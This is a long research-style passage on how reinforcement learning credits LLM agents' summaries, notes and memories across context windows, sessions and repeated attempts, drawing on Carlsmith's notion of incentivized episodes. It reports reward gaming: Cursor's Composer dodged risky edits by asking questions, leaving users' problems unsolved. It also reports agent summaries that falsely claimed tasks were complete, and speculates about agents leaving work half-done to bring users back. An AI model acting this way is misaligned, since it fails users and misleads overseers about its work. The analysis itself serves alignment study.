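On SWE-bench Verified, most of the improvement came without any direct credit for summaries. GLM-4.5-Air gained 4.7 points when trained with its summaries masked, and another 1.9 with full training, which credits the summaries too. That extra gain is small for a test of 200 tasks, and the masked model's score varied by more than that between runs. Crediting summaries seemed to matter more on Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks. Masked training did almost nothing for GLM-4.5-Air there and slightly hurt GLM-4.7-Flash, while full training raised their scores by 4.9 and 6.7 points. Full training came out ahead in all four comparisons, so crediting the summaries probably does help, but the size of the benefit seems to depend on the task.

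The summaries grew longer and more detailed during full training and shrank when they were masked. The masked model's reasoning also became shorter, so its summaries may have shrunk as part of a general trend toward shorter outputs. Direct credit was enough to reverse this trend in the summaries.

This is consistent with Cursor's finding that trained summaries are short. Cursor compared Composer's summaries with those from an elaborate prompt, while Li and colleagues compared a model's summaries with its own earlier ones, and their reward depended only on whether the task was done correctly. Both results fit a model that learns to keep what it needs for later work, which means writing more if its summaries start out vague.

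Li and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5 grade summaries from 79 tasks from 0 to 5. The fully trained model averaged 3.52, compared with 3.30 for the model trained without compaction. Summaries improved most in preserving the user's requirements, and one of the smallest improvements was in how much they helped the agent continue. The share of summaries scoring 2 or lower fell from 22% to 12%, so training may have done more to prevent bad summaries than to improve typical ones.

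The weaker summaries had a few recurring faults. Some recorded that a test had failed but gave the wrong reason. Others described a temporary debugging change as the final solution, or said the task was complete because the tests passed, even though the code still broke an explicit requirement. In one case, the model trained without compaction reported a database failure as current after a later test had succeeded. It kept debugging this nonexistent problem in the next window, and the attempt failed. The time-zone note could go wrong in the same way if the agent fixed the mismatch but left the old warning in its summary.

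A larger window doesn't seem to make this training unnecessary. Li and colleagues trained another copy of GLM-4.5-Air without compaction in a window of 160,000 tokens, twice the usual size. It scored 64.0% on SWE-bench Verified when it could use the whole window. The copy trained with CompactionRL scored 66.4%, although it could use up to four windows of 80,000 tokens. The Chinese company Z.ai has since used the method in training GLM-5.2, a much larger open model. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that GLM-5.2 accepts up to a million tokens of input, so at least one developer considers compaction worth training even with a window that large.

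### Teaching an agent to take notes at all

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that an agent already shows some of the time. This is a problem when the agent has to decide for itself to take notes, but not when the harness requires a summary, because then the agent always writes something.

*MEMENTO* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that answer questions about entire books, some millions of tokens long, using a context window of at most 20,000 tokens. The agent can search the book, read passages and save notes. When the window fills, the harness starts a new one containing only the task, the tool instructions and the saved notes.

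The instructions described the note tool, but the models rarely used it properly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote no notes on a test of 337 questions. GLM-5.3 produced no valid set of notes in 12,000 trial rollouts. Qwen3-8B, the small model the researchers wanted to train, tended to repeat the same note several times in a row, and only about 6% of its rollouts had valid notes. GPT-5.5 came out well after OpenAI began training models for compaction. If it had such training, the skill didn't carry over to an unfamiliar tool, which suggests that models may learn handoffs as a routine for a particular harness.

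GPT-5.5 did not take notes, so it had nothing left after each reset. But its overall score of 13.1% exaggerates the problem, because it gave its answer in the required format in only 21.4% of rollouts. Corrected for this, its score would have been 57.1%.

Since there was so little good note-taking to reinforce, the researchers first taught it by example. They collected rollouts in which GLM-5.3 had answered correctly, removed any notes, and asked GLM-5.3 to insert new ones after important steps or discoveries. Each note was to summarize the findings so far, mistakes to avoid and what to do next. The searches and final answers stayed the same. They then trained Qwen3-8B to imitate about 6,000 of these edited rollouts. GLM-5.3 wrote the notes with access to each rollout's outcome, so the examples taught Qwen3-8B to record details whose importance might not yet be clear during a real task.

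Reinforcement learning came next. Part of the reward depended on whether the notes passed three checks:

- Frequency: every window except the last has at least one note, and the rollout has fewer than five in total.
- Placement: no note is the first tool call in a window or comes directly after another note.
- Diversity: no two notes have more than 80% similarity in the words they use.

These checks concern the form of the notes, and a false or useless note could pass all of them. The complete reward is

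R = aF + F(Y + bM + c[1 − (Y − p)²])

Here Y is 1 if the answer is correct and M is 1 if every note passes the checks; otherwise each is 0. The agent also states its confidence in the answer, p, and the last term rewards high confidence in correct answers and low confidence in wrong ones. F is 1 if the answer is in the required format and shows no sign of an attempt to trick the model that grades it; otherwise F is 0, which makes the whole reward 0. The weights are a, b and c.

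For each question, the researchers ran 16 attempts and calculated each attempt's advantage relative to the group:

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

where the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at that question. Every token in attempt i gets the same advantage, whichever window it is in.

For example, suppose there are four attempts, a correct answer earns 1 point, valid notes earn 0.2, and the other terms make no difference. The rewards might be 1.2 for a correct answer with valid notes, 1 for a correct answer without them, 0.2 for a wrong answer with valid notes, and 0 for a wrong answer without them. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.51, so the advantages are about 1.18, 0.78, −0.78 and −1.18. Valid notes raise the advantage whether the answer is correct or wrong. But a wrong answer with valid notes still has a negative advantage, so training discourages those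 notes, though less than it would without the bonus.

With both stages of training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 36.9% to 67.8%. GLM-5.3, which is about 100 times larger, scored 69.3% in the same harness at nine times the cost. These scores were measured with a feature that returns the agent to an earlier note when it reports low confidence in its answer. Without that feature, the trained model scored 66.3%.

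Neither stage worked as well alone. Without the confidence feature, imitation alone reached 42.4% and reinforcement learning alone reached 57.5%. The model trained only with reinforcement learning almost completely stopped using compaction within 20 training steps and never resumed. The researchers think it so rarely produced a useful note that it learned to avoid the tool. As with SUPO's unfinished rollouts, rewarding the final answer didn't automatically encourage handoffs, because an agent that took poor notes was correct more often when it finished in one window.

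Better notes account for only part of the improvement. When Zhang and colleagues confined the models to a single window, with no later window to write for, training still raised accuracy from 29.6% to 58.6%. Letting the trained model carry its notes into new windows added 8.3 points. So Qwen3-8B mostly learned to search a book and answer questions about it. The researchers haven't tested whether its note-taking transfers to other work, such as programming.

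## Does this training reward the agent for what happens in later windows?

This training does reward an agent for what happens in later windows, up to the moment the attempt is scored. Composer's summaries and Qwen3-8B's notes were useful only after the window that produced them had closed, but training still rewarded them because the final score counted toward everything the model had written during the attempt. Training doesn't normally reward the agent for anything that happens after scoring, such as in a new session next month.

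### What counts as an episode

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, distinguishes two meanings of "episode". One is the incentivized episode, the span of time after an action over which training directly pressures the model to care about consequences. A consequence falls within this span only if it happens early enough for a training update to respond to it. If a training run lasts from January to July, the incentivized episode may be much shorter than six months, but it can't be longer, because no update could have responded to anything after July.

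The intuitive episode is a natural-looking unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, that developers call an episode and reward at the end. It often matches the span over which training pushes the model to think ahead, because developers tend to reset the environment between units, so a move in one game can't affect the next. But Carlsmith warns that the two can differ. For example, someone might call the prediction of a single token an episode and conclude that training never pushes language models to think further ahead. Carlsmith understands this to be a mistake, because training also shapes the model's processing at one token to help it predict later ones.

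In another of Carlsmith's examples, an agent can either take 1 point for itself each day or give 10 points to the next day's agent. If the day is the incentivized episode, training should teach the agent to take the point. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested simple agents in a similar game. Agents trained with a basic policy-gradient method, from the family developers mostly use for reinforcement learning on language models, learned to take the point. Agents trained with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, sometimes learned to give, even though the researchers had set the algorithm to ignore future reward. Carlsmith therefore recommends studying the details of a training process, and running experiments, before assuming that its incentives stop at the end of an "episode".

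By Carlsmith's definition, the incentivized episode is the whole chained rollout, not a single context window. The summary and files carry work forward into the next window, and training uses the final score to credit work in earlier windows. If the password-reset agent writes its time-zone note in the first window and the tests run three hours later, the training software waits for the test results before making the note more or less likely. A window is easy to mistake for an episode because the model loses most of what it saw when the window closes, and because SUPO and CompactionRL process each window's text separately during training.

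Developers intended this training to reward the agent for what happens in later windows. Cassano and Rush say Composer was trained to summarize so that it could learn from attempts much longer than its context window. Li and colleagues say CompactionRL extends the training horizon while the window stays the same size.

### A note in the first of two windows

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the password-reset task takes two windows. The agent must get the reset email working in the first, then fix the expiry bug and build the page in the second. If it writes a careful note about the time zones, it has fewer tokens left for checking the email code, so the chance that the email works by the end of the first window falls from 0.95 to 0.90. But the note raises the whole feature's chance of passing its tests from 0.5 to 0.8.

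| What the developer scores | Without the note | With the note | Advantage of the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each window alone | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| The finished feature, with the score shared across both windows | 0.50 | 0.80 | +0.30 |

Scoring each window alone discourages the note, and sharing the final score encourages it. The note has the same effects in both cases.

These figures assume that the agent almost never writes such notes, so the expected score is the score without one. If it wrote the note in half its attempts, the expected final score would be 0.65. Writing the note would then have an advantage of +0.15, and leaving it out −0.15. Training would still make the note more likely, but this effect would weaken as the agent wrote it more often.

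A developer could also reward both results. Adding the two scores gives the note an advantage of +0.25. Training would discourage the note only if the first window's score counted more than six times as much as the final score.

A researcher could measure the +0.30 directly by saving the agent and its files just before it writes the note, then running many attempts from that point, some with the note and some without. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for assigning credit, proves that comparisons from a restored state give an unbiased estimate of an action's effect if both branches continue under the same conditions. Ordinary training compares whole attempts, which may differ in hundreds of other ways. In one coding setup the survey cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt.

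This makes the credit for a note noisy. Suppose the developer runs eight attempts at the task, four with the note and four without. With the success rates above, the attempts without the note will do at least as well as the others about 28% of the time. When that happens, training either doesn't reinforce writing the note or makes it less likely. Over many groups of attempts, training should still make the note more likely, because the success rate is 0.8 with it and 0.5 without it. So an agent can have an incentive to prepare for later windows and still take a long time to learn how.

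### Why masking the summaries doesn't help

A developer who wants the agent to care only about its current window might try leaving the summaries out of the training update, as Li and colleagues did in their masked version of CompactionRL. Training then gives no direct credit for the wording of a summary, but it still rewards everything else the agent does in the early windows based on the final score.

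Many of those other actions also prepare for later work. The password-reset agent might run a test that shows which clock is wrong, give a function a clear name, or leave a comment about time zones beside the expiry code. If the agent had written the example's note as a code comment, the comment would still have the +0.30 advantage with summaries masked. The agent would also have an incentive to find out things worth summarizing, even though training never rewarded the summary itself. Masking removes one kind of handoff from the update but doesn't shorten the incentivized episode.

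To make the training myopic at the window level, the developer would have to stop later results from affecting any token in an earlier window. For example, they could score each window only on what the agent had achieved by the end of that window.

A score given at the end of the first window can still favor a note that helps later windows. Suppose a developer set that score by using CompactionRL's critic to predict the final outcome. An accurate critic would predict 0.8 with the note and 0.5 without it, so the note would again have an advantage of +0.30. Carlsmith doesn't count this as a longer incentivized episode, because the update responds to a prediction, not to the consequence itself. But Carlsmith points out that developers could use such predictions to train an agent to optimize over a long period, even with short episodes.

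### How much discounting weakens the credit

CompactionRL's correction for distance reduces the credit that reaches early tokens. Its discount factor is 1, so the objective still counts the final score in full. The reduction comes from λ, the other factor in the correction, which Li and colleagues calculate as

λ = 1 − 1/(1.5l)

where l is the length of the response. Over a distance of l tokens, the weight on the final score falls to about e^(−2/3), or 0.51. If l is the length of one segment, the first token in a rollout of four equal segments gets about 0.51⁴ of the full weight, or 0.07. If l is the length of the whole rollout, the first token still gets about 0.51.

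In the example, a weight of 0.07 would reduce the note's advantage from +0.30 to about +0.02. Training would still encourage the note, but more slowly. CompactionRL gives no separate reward at the end of the first window that could outweigh this advantage.

The result can change if the developer also scores the first window. Suppose that score counts at full weight and writing the note lowers it by 0.05. The later gain of 0.30 no longer makes up for this loss once the gain's weight falls below one-sixth. If the weight is multiplied by 0.9999 for each token, this takes about 18,000 tokens. A note that helped only after that point would earn less reward than more work on the email, but one that helped sooner could still be worthwhile.

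A steep enough discount would nearly eliminate credit from later windows. At γ = 0.999 per token, a reward 10,000 tokens away counts for less than one ten-thousandth of its original value. But the discount depends on distance in tokens, regardless of window boundaries, so it would shrink a reward 10,000 tokens away in the same window just as much. The agent would then get almost no credit for the early stages of any long piece of work.

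Nor does a discount factor of 0 guarantee a short incentivized episode. Fei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B*, trained a model at the Chinese company Tencent to maintain a long-term memory of conversations. The model reads a conversation in chunks of about ten turns and updates the memory after each one. After as many as five chunks, the training software tests the memory by having another model use it to answer questions. The score for chunk t is

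s[t] = (p[t] + γp[t+1] + γ²p[t+2] + …) + 2o[t] − 0.3g[t]

Here p[t] measures how well the answers recover facts from chunk t and whether the model kept irrelevant remarks, such as generic encouragement, out of the memory. The term o[t] comes from harder questions that may combine several chunks, and measures how much of chunk t's contribution the answers recover. The last term, g[t], penalizes the model for letting the memory grow too quickly.

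Fei and colleagues set γ to 0, which removes the later chunks' p scores from the sum and would make the agent completely myopic by the textbook definition. The reward still depends on later updates, because the questions come only after the model has processed all the chunks in the group, and p[t] and o[t] both depend on what is left in the memory by then. A fact from the first chunk earns credit for surviving four more rounds of updates, so the discount factor alone doesn't show how far ahead the reward reaches.

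### Where the credit stops

Suppose the password-reset agent learns that this user prefers small database changes and could save that preference for an unrelated project next month. Again using invented numbers, suppose saving it lowers the chance of success on the current task by 0.01 and raises the chance of success next month from 0.6 to 0.8. If the developer scores only the current task, the note has an advantage of −0.01. The gain of 0.2 comes after scoring, so it can't affect the update.

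If writing the note didn't affect the agent's reward, training wouldn't directly encourage or discourage it. An agent might still write it out of a habit it picked up elsewhere, or because it had formed a goal that extends beyond the episode. Composer's penalty for extra tokens and tool calls would slightly reduce the reward for writing even a harmless note.

A later window and a later session might seem much alike to the agent, especially if the harness uses context resets, because in both its successor can't see the earlier work and has to rely on what the agent wrote down. For training, the difference is whether the successor works before or after the score is given. Anthropic's November harness builds an app over many sessions, each starting with a fresh context. If a developer trained an agent in that harness and gave one score to the finished app, all the sessions would be part of the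 same incentivized episode. If the developer scored and credited each feature separately, the agent's progress file would help only later episodes.

Researchers have already trained memory-writing models with rewards that cross session boundaries. Yan, Bahloul and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-R2*, used conversations divided into sessions and increased the maximum from 8 sessions to 16 and then 32. One part of the training rewards the model's work in session t by

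rₜ = score(M, Qₜ) − penalty(M)

where M is the memory left after the final session and Qₜ is the set of questions that depend on information from session t. The penalty applies if the memory is too large. In a 32-session conversation, a fact recorded in session 1 earns this reward only if it is still in the memory 31 sessions later.

The formula counts a wrong answer against the session the missing fact came from, even if a later session deleted it. If the model deletes a fact from session 1 while processing session 20, the resulting wrong answer lowers the reward for session 1. The reward for session 20 doesn't fall unless its own questions also need the fact, and it may rise slightly if the deletion brings the memory closer to its size limit. The model therefore has more incentive to record facts in a form that will last than to protect what earlier sessions recorded.

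Yan and colleagues also rerun selected sessions several times from the same saved memory and score the results as soon as the session ends. This makes the comparison fairer, much like the restored-state test for the time-zone note, but the scores cover only one session. The same training run therefore has both a short horizon and a long one, so a model can't safely ignore later sessions just because part of its training scores only the current one.

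In *Learning to Remember*, Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called UMA to build a memory before it knows what questions it will be asked. For each text, UMA makes 16 versions of the memory, then answers the same questions with each version in separate sessions. The average result for each version becomes part of the reward for every session that built it. If UMA answered three out of four questions correctly, each of those sessions would receive 0.75, plus up to 0.5 for using its tools correctly. Since any of the questions might come up, UMA has an incentive to write notes that are useful for many purposes. Its average score on 13 benchmarks was 75.9%, compared with 59.7% without reinforcement learning. However, UMA also learned to answer questions during this training, so better notes may explain only part of the gain.

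Hy-Memory is the clearest example of a memory that stays in use after training stops assigning credit for writing it. Training assigns credit across a group of five chunks, even when the group crosses from one session into another. At the end of the group, the training software keeps the best of eight memories and uses it to start the next group. If that memory lacks a fact the model needs later, the error carries forward, but no later update can penalize the original omission. Fei and colleagues list this among the method's limitations, though it might be an advantage for someone who wanted to limit the model's horizon.

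All three projects used prepared conversations or documents, so the model's notes could change the answers to later questions but not what a person decided to do next.

### Training on live use

When a developer trains an agent on its work for real users, the developer can measure later sessions. Cursor trains Composer this way. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company gives users a version of the model, turns their responses into rewards and updates the model. The cycle takes about five hours. Most interactions are short enough that Composer gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit.

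Cursor doesn't say that it gives one session credit for what happens in another. In a test comparing versions of the model, it found that Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to persist in the codebase after this training, but it doesn't describe using persistence as a reward. If it did, whether later sessions affected the reward would depend on how long Cursor waited before checking. Checking after an hour would reward edits that the user didn't immediately undo, but after a month the edits would also have to survive further work, including work in other sessions.

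Composer has already exploited a gap in its reward. Part of the reward came from the edits it made, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. This left the user's problem unsolved, but Composer couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the behavior through its monitoring and changed the reward.

Cursor expects agents to spend longer working in the background, with users returning every few hours or less often to judge a complete result. It is adapting its training to this slower feedback. Training this way would lengthen the incentivized episode to several hours, though the episode could still end with the current task.

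Developers can also use later behavior to choose a reward without rewarding that behavior directly. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) compares several kinds of feedback on Meta's AI assistant by how well they predict whether a new user will still be active 8 to 14 days after first using it. "Love" reactions had the strongest relationship, even after controlling for first-day use. Meta then trained a reward model to predict those reactions. A response can score highly whether or not that user comes back, so the return visit is outside the incentivized episode. But the developers chose the score partly because it is associated with people returning, so training might still favor responses that bring them back.

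Pinterest has gone further with its recommendation system, which isn't a language-model agent. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes rewards for what users do after they respond to a recommendation, including engaging more deeply in the same session and showing interest in new uses of the site. Pinterest has deployed the system in several parts of its service, but the paper leaves more sophisticated rewards, such as those for return visits, to future work.

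A coding-agent developer could connect sessions more directly by recording which notes a later session used, waiting for that session's result, and including it in the reward for the session that wrote the notes. In the database-preferences example, the note's advantage would change from −0.01 to +0.19 if both tasks counted equally. The incentivized episode would then last at least a month. The developer would also find it harder to tell whether the note had helped, because the user, the codebase and the model might all have changed in the meantime.

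A less direct method would be to test two versions of an agent for a month and keep the one whose users had better results. Carlsmith calls this kind of selection an "outer loop" and expects that in many cases it would exert much weaker pressure than the training updates. A single choice between two versions provides at most one bit of information, while an update can adjust the whole model. Still, repeated choices could favor agents that prepare for later sessions, even if each training rollout ended with the current task.

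The effect would depend on what the developer measured. Rewarding an agent if the project succeeded a month later would encourage useful notes and maintainable code. Rewarding it if the user came back could encourage those too, but could also encourage the agent to leave a problem half-solved so that the user had to return.

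## Do agents trained across attempts give up present reward for later reward?

Agents trained across attempts sometimes appear to give up present reward for later reward. In two of the three tasks in one experiment, such an agent did worse than an ordinarily trained agent on its first attempt and better by its third. Trading present reward for later reward would produce this pattern, but so would other things, and similar training doesn't always produce it.

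When researchers train agents across attempts, they score each attempt, so they can see whether an agent loses reward early and gains it later. They call this meta-reinforcement learning because the agent practices on many tasks to learn faster within a new one. The compaction experiments can't show this trade-off because only the finished task is scored, so an agent that uses tokens on a summary has no separate first-window score to lose.

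### Three attempts at one task

In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, with a method called LaMer. The agent gets up to three attempts at the same task, such as one board of the game Minesweeper. After a failure, it writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt, then begins again from the same starting position. By default, it can see its reflections and a full record of its earlier attempts. The trial ends when the agent succeeds or runs out of attempts.

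The return for an action at step t of attempt n is

G(n, t) = g(n, t) + γg(n+1, 0) + γ²g(n+2, 0) + …

Here g(n, t) is the reward from step t to the end of attempt n, g(n+1, 0) is the reward from the whole of the next attempt, and γ is a discount factor between attempts, normally 0.6. A second discount factor applies to the steps within an attempt. Success earns 10 points, so if we ignore that second factor, an action in the first attempt gets 10 points of credit if that attempt succeeds, 6 if the second does and 3.6 if the third does.

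The reflection is a handoff that the agent writes after a failed attempt, and the reward for it comes from the next attempt. Writing it can't lower the score of an attempt that is already over, so the agent can only give up present reward earlier, while it is playing. In Minesweeper, for example, the mines stay in the same places between attempts, so an agent could open a risky cell to learn what is there, even though it might lose the current attempt.

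The table compares LaMer with GiGPO, the best ordinary reinforcement-learning method in the experiment. LaMer also uses GiGPO for its updates. Each figure is the share of tasks the agent had solved by that attempt.

| Task | Method | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minesweeper | GiGPO | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| Minesweeper | LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
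| Webshop (simulated online shopping) | GiGPO | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| Webshop | LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzle) | GiGPO | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |

The LaMer agent started 7.9 points behind on Minesweeper and finished 19.3 points ahead. On Webshop, it started 5.6 points behind and finished 13.9 ahead. It was not behind on the first attempt at Sokoban, possibly because the whole board is visible from the start and the agent has less to find out.

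LaMer's return favors this trade. If we again ignore the discount within attempts, the table gives the LaMer agent an average of 6.0 points per Minesweeper trial and the GiGPO agent 5.4. If only the first attempt counted, the LaMer agent would earn 4.4 and the GiGPO agent 5.2. The LaMer agent has the higher return whenever the discount factor between attempts is above about 0.36 on Minesweeper and 0.33 on Webshop.

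The GiGPO agent didn't see its earlier attempts in this comparison. When Jiang and colleagues gave it the same kind of memory as LaMer, its third-attempt score rose to 60.4% on Minesweeper and fell to 74.0% on Webshop. Memory therefore explains some of LaMer's advantage on Minesweeper, but not most of it.

With only its reflections in memory, the agent solved 80.5% of Minesweeper boards by the third attempt, compared with 74.4% when it also had the full record and 69.5% with the record alone. Reflections alone also worked best on Webshop and Sokoban, though on Sokoban by only half a point. Jiang and colleagues suggest that reflections give the agent more concise and focused guidance.

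They aren't always good guidance. In one published example, the agent recommends opening a Minesweeper cell because it isn't next to any revealed cell, then notes that the same cell is next to a revealed 2.

### Was the lower first score a sacrifice?

The LaMer agent may have done worse at first because it was exploring. Jiang and colleagues found that its moves were more varied than the GiGPO agent's but less varied than the untrained model's.

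But the LaMer agent also had less practice at first attempts, and might have been worse at them for that reason alone. To give both methods the same number of attempts, Jiang and colleagues trained GiGPO on 24 separate attempts at each task and LaMer on eight trials of up to three attempts each. GiGPO therefore had 24 first attempts at each task, and LaMer had eight.

The first-attempt score didn't always fall, either. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, LaMer scored 47.7% on its first attempt at Minesweeper and GiGPO scored 39.1%. On Sokoban, LaMer scored 17.6% and GiGPO scored 5.9%. The LaMer agent may still have scored lower on its first attempt than it could have, but these results don't show that.

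A better test would keep the three attempts and change only how much the later ones count. Jiang and colleagues varied this weight through the discount factor between attempts. Third-attempt success was highest at a discount factor of about 0.6 on Sokoban and Webshop and about 0.9 on Minesweeper, so giving later attempts more weight helped on some tasks only up to a point. Their discussion covers the final success rate, but a sacrifice of present reward would show up as a first-attempt score that fell as the discount factor rose.

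Even if an agent clearly gave up present reward, its aim would be uncertain. It might be exploring to succeed later, or it might have learned a fixed habit of opening informative cells first. The published game instructions don't tell the agent how many attempts it will get, so it would presumably play the same way if it had only one. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could tell the agent that the current attempt is its last. An agent that explored to help later attempts should then stop exploring, while one acting from habit might continue.

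All three attempts also belong to one scored trial, so they form one incentivized episode. An agent that gives up the first attempt to win the third shows that it can trade earlier reward for later reward within that episode. This doesn't show that it would give up reward for anything after the trial.

### Giving the last attempt more weight

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, adapted LaMer's return to put more emphasis on the final attempt. They also used three attempts and a discount factor of 0.6. Leaving out steps within an attempt, their printed formula is

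Gₙ = Dₙ + γGₙ₊₁ + γ²Gₙ₊₂ + …

where Dₙ is the reward for attempt n. In LaMer's formula, each later term is the reward from one attempt. Here, each later term is a full return, which already includes the attempts after it.

The third attempt's reward therefore enters the first attempt's return twice, once directly with a weight of 0.6² = 0.36 and once through the second attempt's return with a weight of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

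| Reward from | Weight in LaMer | Weight in MAGE, as printed |
|---|---|---|
| The current attempt | 1 | 1 |
| The next attempt | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Two attempts later | 0.36 | 0.72 |

A reward k attempts later has a weight of 2ᵏ⁻¹γᵏ. If γ is above 0.5, the weight grows with each attempt after the next one. In a ten-attempt trial at γ = 0.6, the last attempt's reward would count about 2.6 times as much toward the first attempt as the first attempt's own reward. The agent's training would then become less myopic as the trial got longer, even with a discount factor below 1.

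MAGE also rewards improvement instead of the score itself. Dₙ is the score on attempt n minus the score on the attempt before it, with the score before the first attempt counted as 0. If the three scores are R₁, R₂ and R₃, the first attempt's return is

R₁ + 0.6(R₂ − R₁) + 0.72(R₃ − R₂) = 0.4R₁ − 0.12R₂ + 0.72R₃

If the training software follows the printed formula, the third attempt counts 1.8 times as much as the first, and success on the second slightly reduces the credit for what the agent did in the first. Without the double counting, the weights would be 0.4, 0.24 and 0.36. The agent still has no reason to fail the first attempt on purpose, because R₁ has a positive weight, but failing loses it less credit than it would in LaMer.

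Yang and colleagues state that their agent has no incentive to do well on the first two attempts. This holds for their overall objective, an undiscounted sum of the improvements, because the earlier scores cancel and only the last one remains. But the discounted return still gives the first attempt some weight.

They describe the agent's results on Sokoban as "slow-start, high-finish". Its success rate rose from 40.6% on the first attempt to 77.3%. On WebShop, it rose from 66.4% to 100% by the fifth attempt. These figures count a task as solved if any attempt so far has succeeded, so some improvement would come from extra tries alone. The low starting scores also don't show how well the agent could have done if it had trained only for the first attempt.

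Yang and colleagues also tried a return like LaMer's. With it, performance on WebShop improved by only about 0.8 points across attempts, compared with the 21 points Jiang and colleagues reported for LaMer. The two experiments used different settings, including whether the model reasoned at length before acting, so neither result refutes the other. But the trade-off between early and late attempts evidently depends on more than the discount factor.

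### Other ways to credit later attempts

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, did not discount later rewards. Their method, ORBIT, adds up the successes over three attempts and gives every token in the trial the same credit. An early success is worth as much as a late one, and because a success doesn't end the trial, the agent can succeed again in later attempts.

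The ORBIT agent's ability to learn from earlier attempts carried over to new games. The agent trained on five games, including Minesweeper and Wordle, and was then tested on two it hadn't seen. By the third attempt, it solved 55% of mazes and 59% of Mastermind games, in which the player works out a hidden sequence from feedback on each guess. An agent that had trained on single attempts solved 45% and 21%.

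In the mazes, the ORBIT agent also explored slightly more after failing, visiting an average of 4.7 new locations on its second attempt, compared with 4.1 for the ordinarily trained agent and 1.6 for the untrained model. This doesn't require giving up present reward, because repeating a route that has just failed is unlikely to earn anything. A larger version of the model provides better evidence of a trade-off, because its success on the first attempt could drop even as its later attempts improved. Lin and colleagues think it may have been gathering information early on, but they didn't test this separately.

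Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search*, come closer to isolating the effect of later credit. Their agent searches for the answer to a question, reflects, and tries again, without learning whether its first answer was right. They compared a discount factor of 1, which credits early attempts for later answers, with a discount factor of 0, which credits each attempt only for its own answer. Average accuracy over seven sets of questions was 46.0% with a discount factor of 1 and 43.8% with 0. Crediting early attempts for later answers therefore helped a little, but these scores are for the final answer, so they don't show how the accuracy of the first answer changed.

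In another version, Xiao and colleagues gave the first two attempts no reward of their own, so the agent could use them purely to prepare for the later ones. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 43.2% on a set of questions that need long searches, but fell on all seven other sets. Leaving early attempts unrewarded seems to help mainly when the agent has a lot to find out.

All these agents repeat a single task. *Connect the Dots* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent on a series of different tasks in the same environment, which is more like a coding agent returning to a codebase. In one game, the agent has to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole, but it doesn't know which direction each of its four controls moves it. The controls stay the same for four maps in a row. After each map, the agent updates a short set of notes for the next one.

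The notes get a small reward for correct formatting and otherwise depend on later maps. If f is the formatting reward and r₂, r₃ and r₄ are the rewards for the last three maps, the return for the notes written after the first map is

(f + r₂ + r₃ + r₄) / 4

The return for the agent's moves on the first map is the average of all four map rewards, with no discount. Suppose testing the controls lowers the chance of crossing the first map by 0.2 and raises the chance on each later map by 0.1. The average return rises by 0.025, so training favors testing.

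After training, success rose from 18% to 45% on the first map and from 28% to 76% on the fourth. The agent clearly learned to pass on useful information, but we can't tell from these numbers alone whether success on the first map would have risen more if the later maps hadn't counted. The agent also reads in its instructions that what it learns may help with later tasks, which might be part of why it explores.

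Chen and colleagues leave open whether training on games like this would produce a coding agent that keeps a repository healthy over a long period.

### A game with a known cost

It is uncertain whether the LaMer agent gave up any present reward, because nobody knows exactly what its best first attempt would have been. Krueger and colleagues avoided this problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* with a game in which helping the next round reduces the current round's reward by a fixed amount. "Auto-induced distributional shift" means that a system's own actions change the situations it faces later. An incentive is "hidden" if it exists but the training method doesn't lead the system to act on it.

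In each round, an agent cooperates or defects, and its reward also depends on what it did in the round before, which it can't see:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current round's reward by 0.5 and raises the next round's by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, while one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues trained agents with a discount factor of 0, so an agent whose training was truly myopic should defect every time.

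Plain policy-gradient agents almost always defected, taking present reward over later reward. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. With large populations and frequent replacement, the agents often cooperated, even though each agent's own training still ignored future reward.

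One reason is that this kind of selection, which Carlsmith calls the "outer loop", can cover a longer period than the training it selects from. Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with a second layer of reinforcement learning. The agents cooperated when this layer maximized total reward over several rounds, but stopped cooperating when it maximized reward over only one.

But population-based training sometimes produced cooperation even when it selected agents after every round, so a longer period between selections can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues think it also favored cooperators because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last round too, and so tends to have a higher reward.

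They tested this idea with Q-learning, because the same correlation can distort its running estimates. If the agent's previous action were random, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating would earn −0.5. But the agent usually repeats itself, so it mostly cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defects after defecting, for a reward of −0.5. Cooperation can then look at least as good as defection, although it always lowers the current round's reward.

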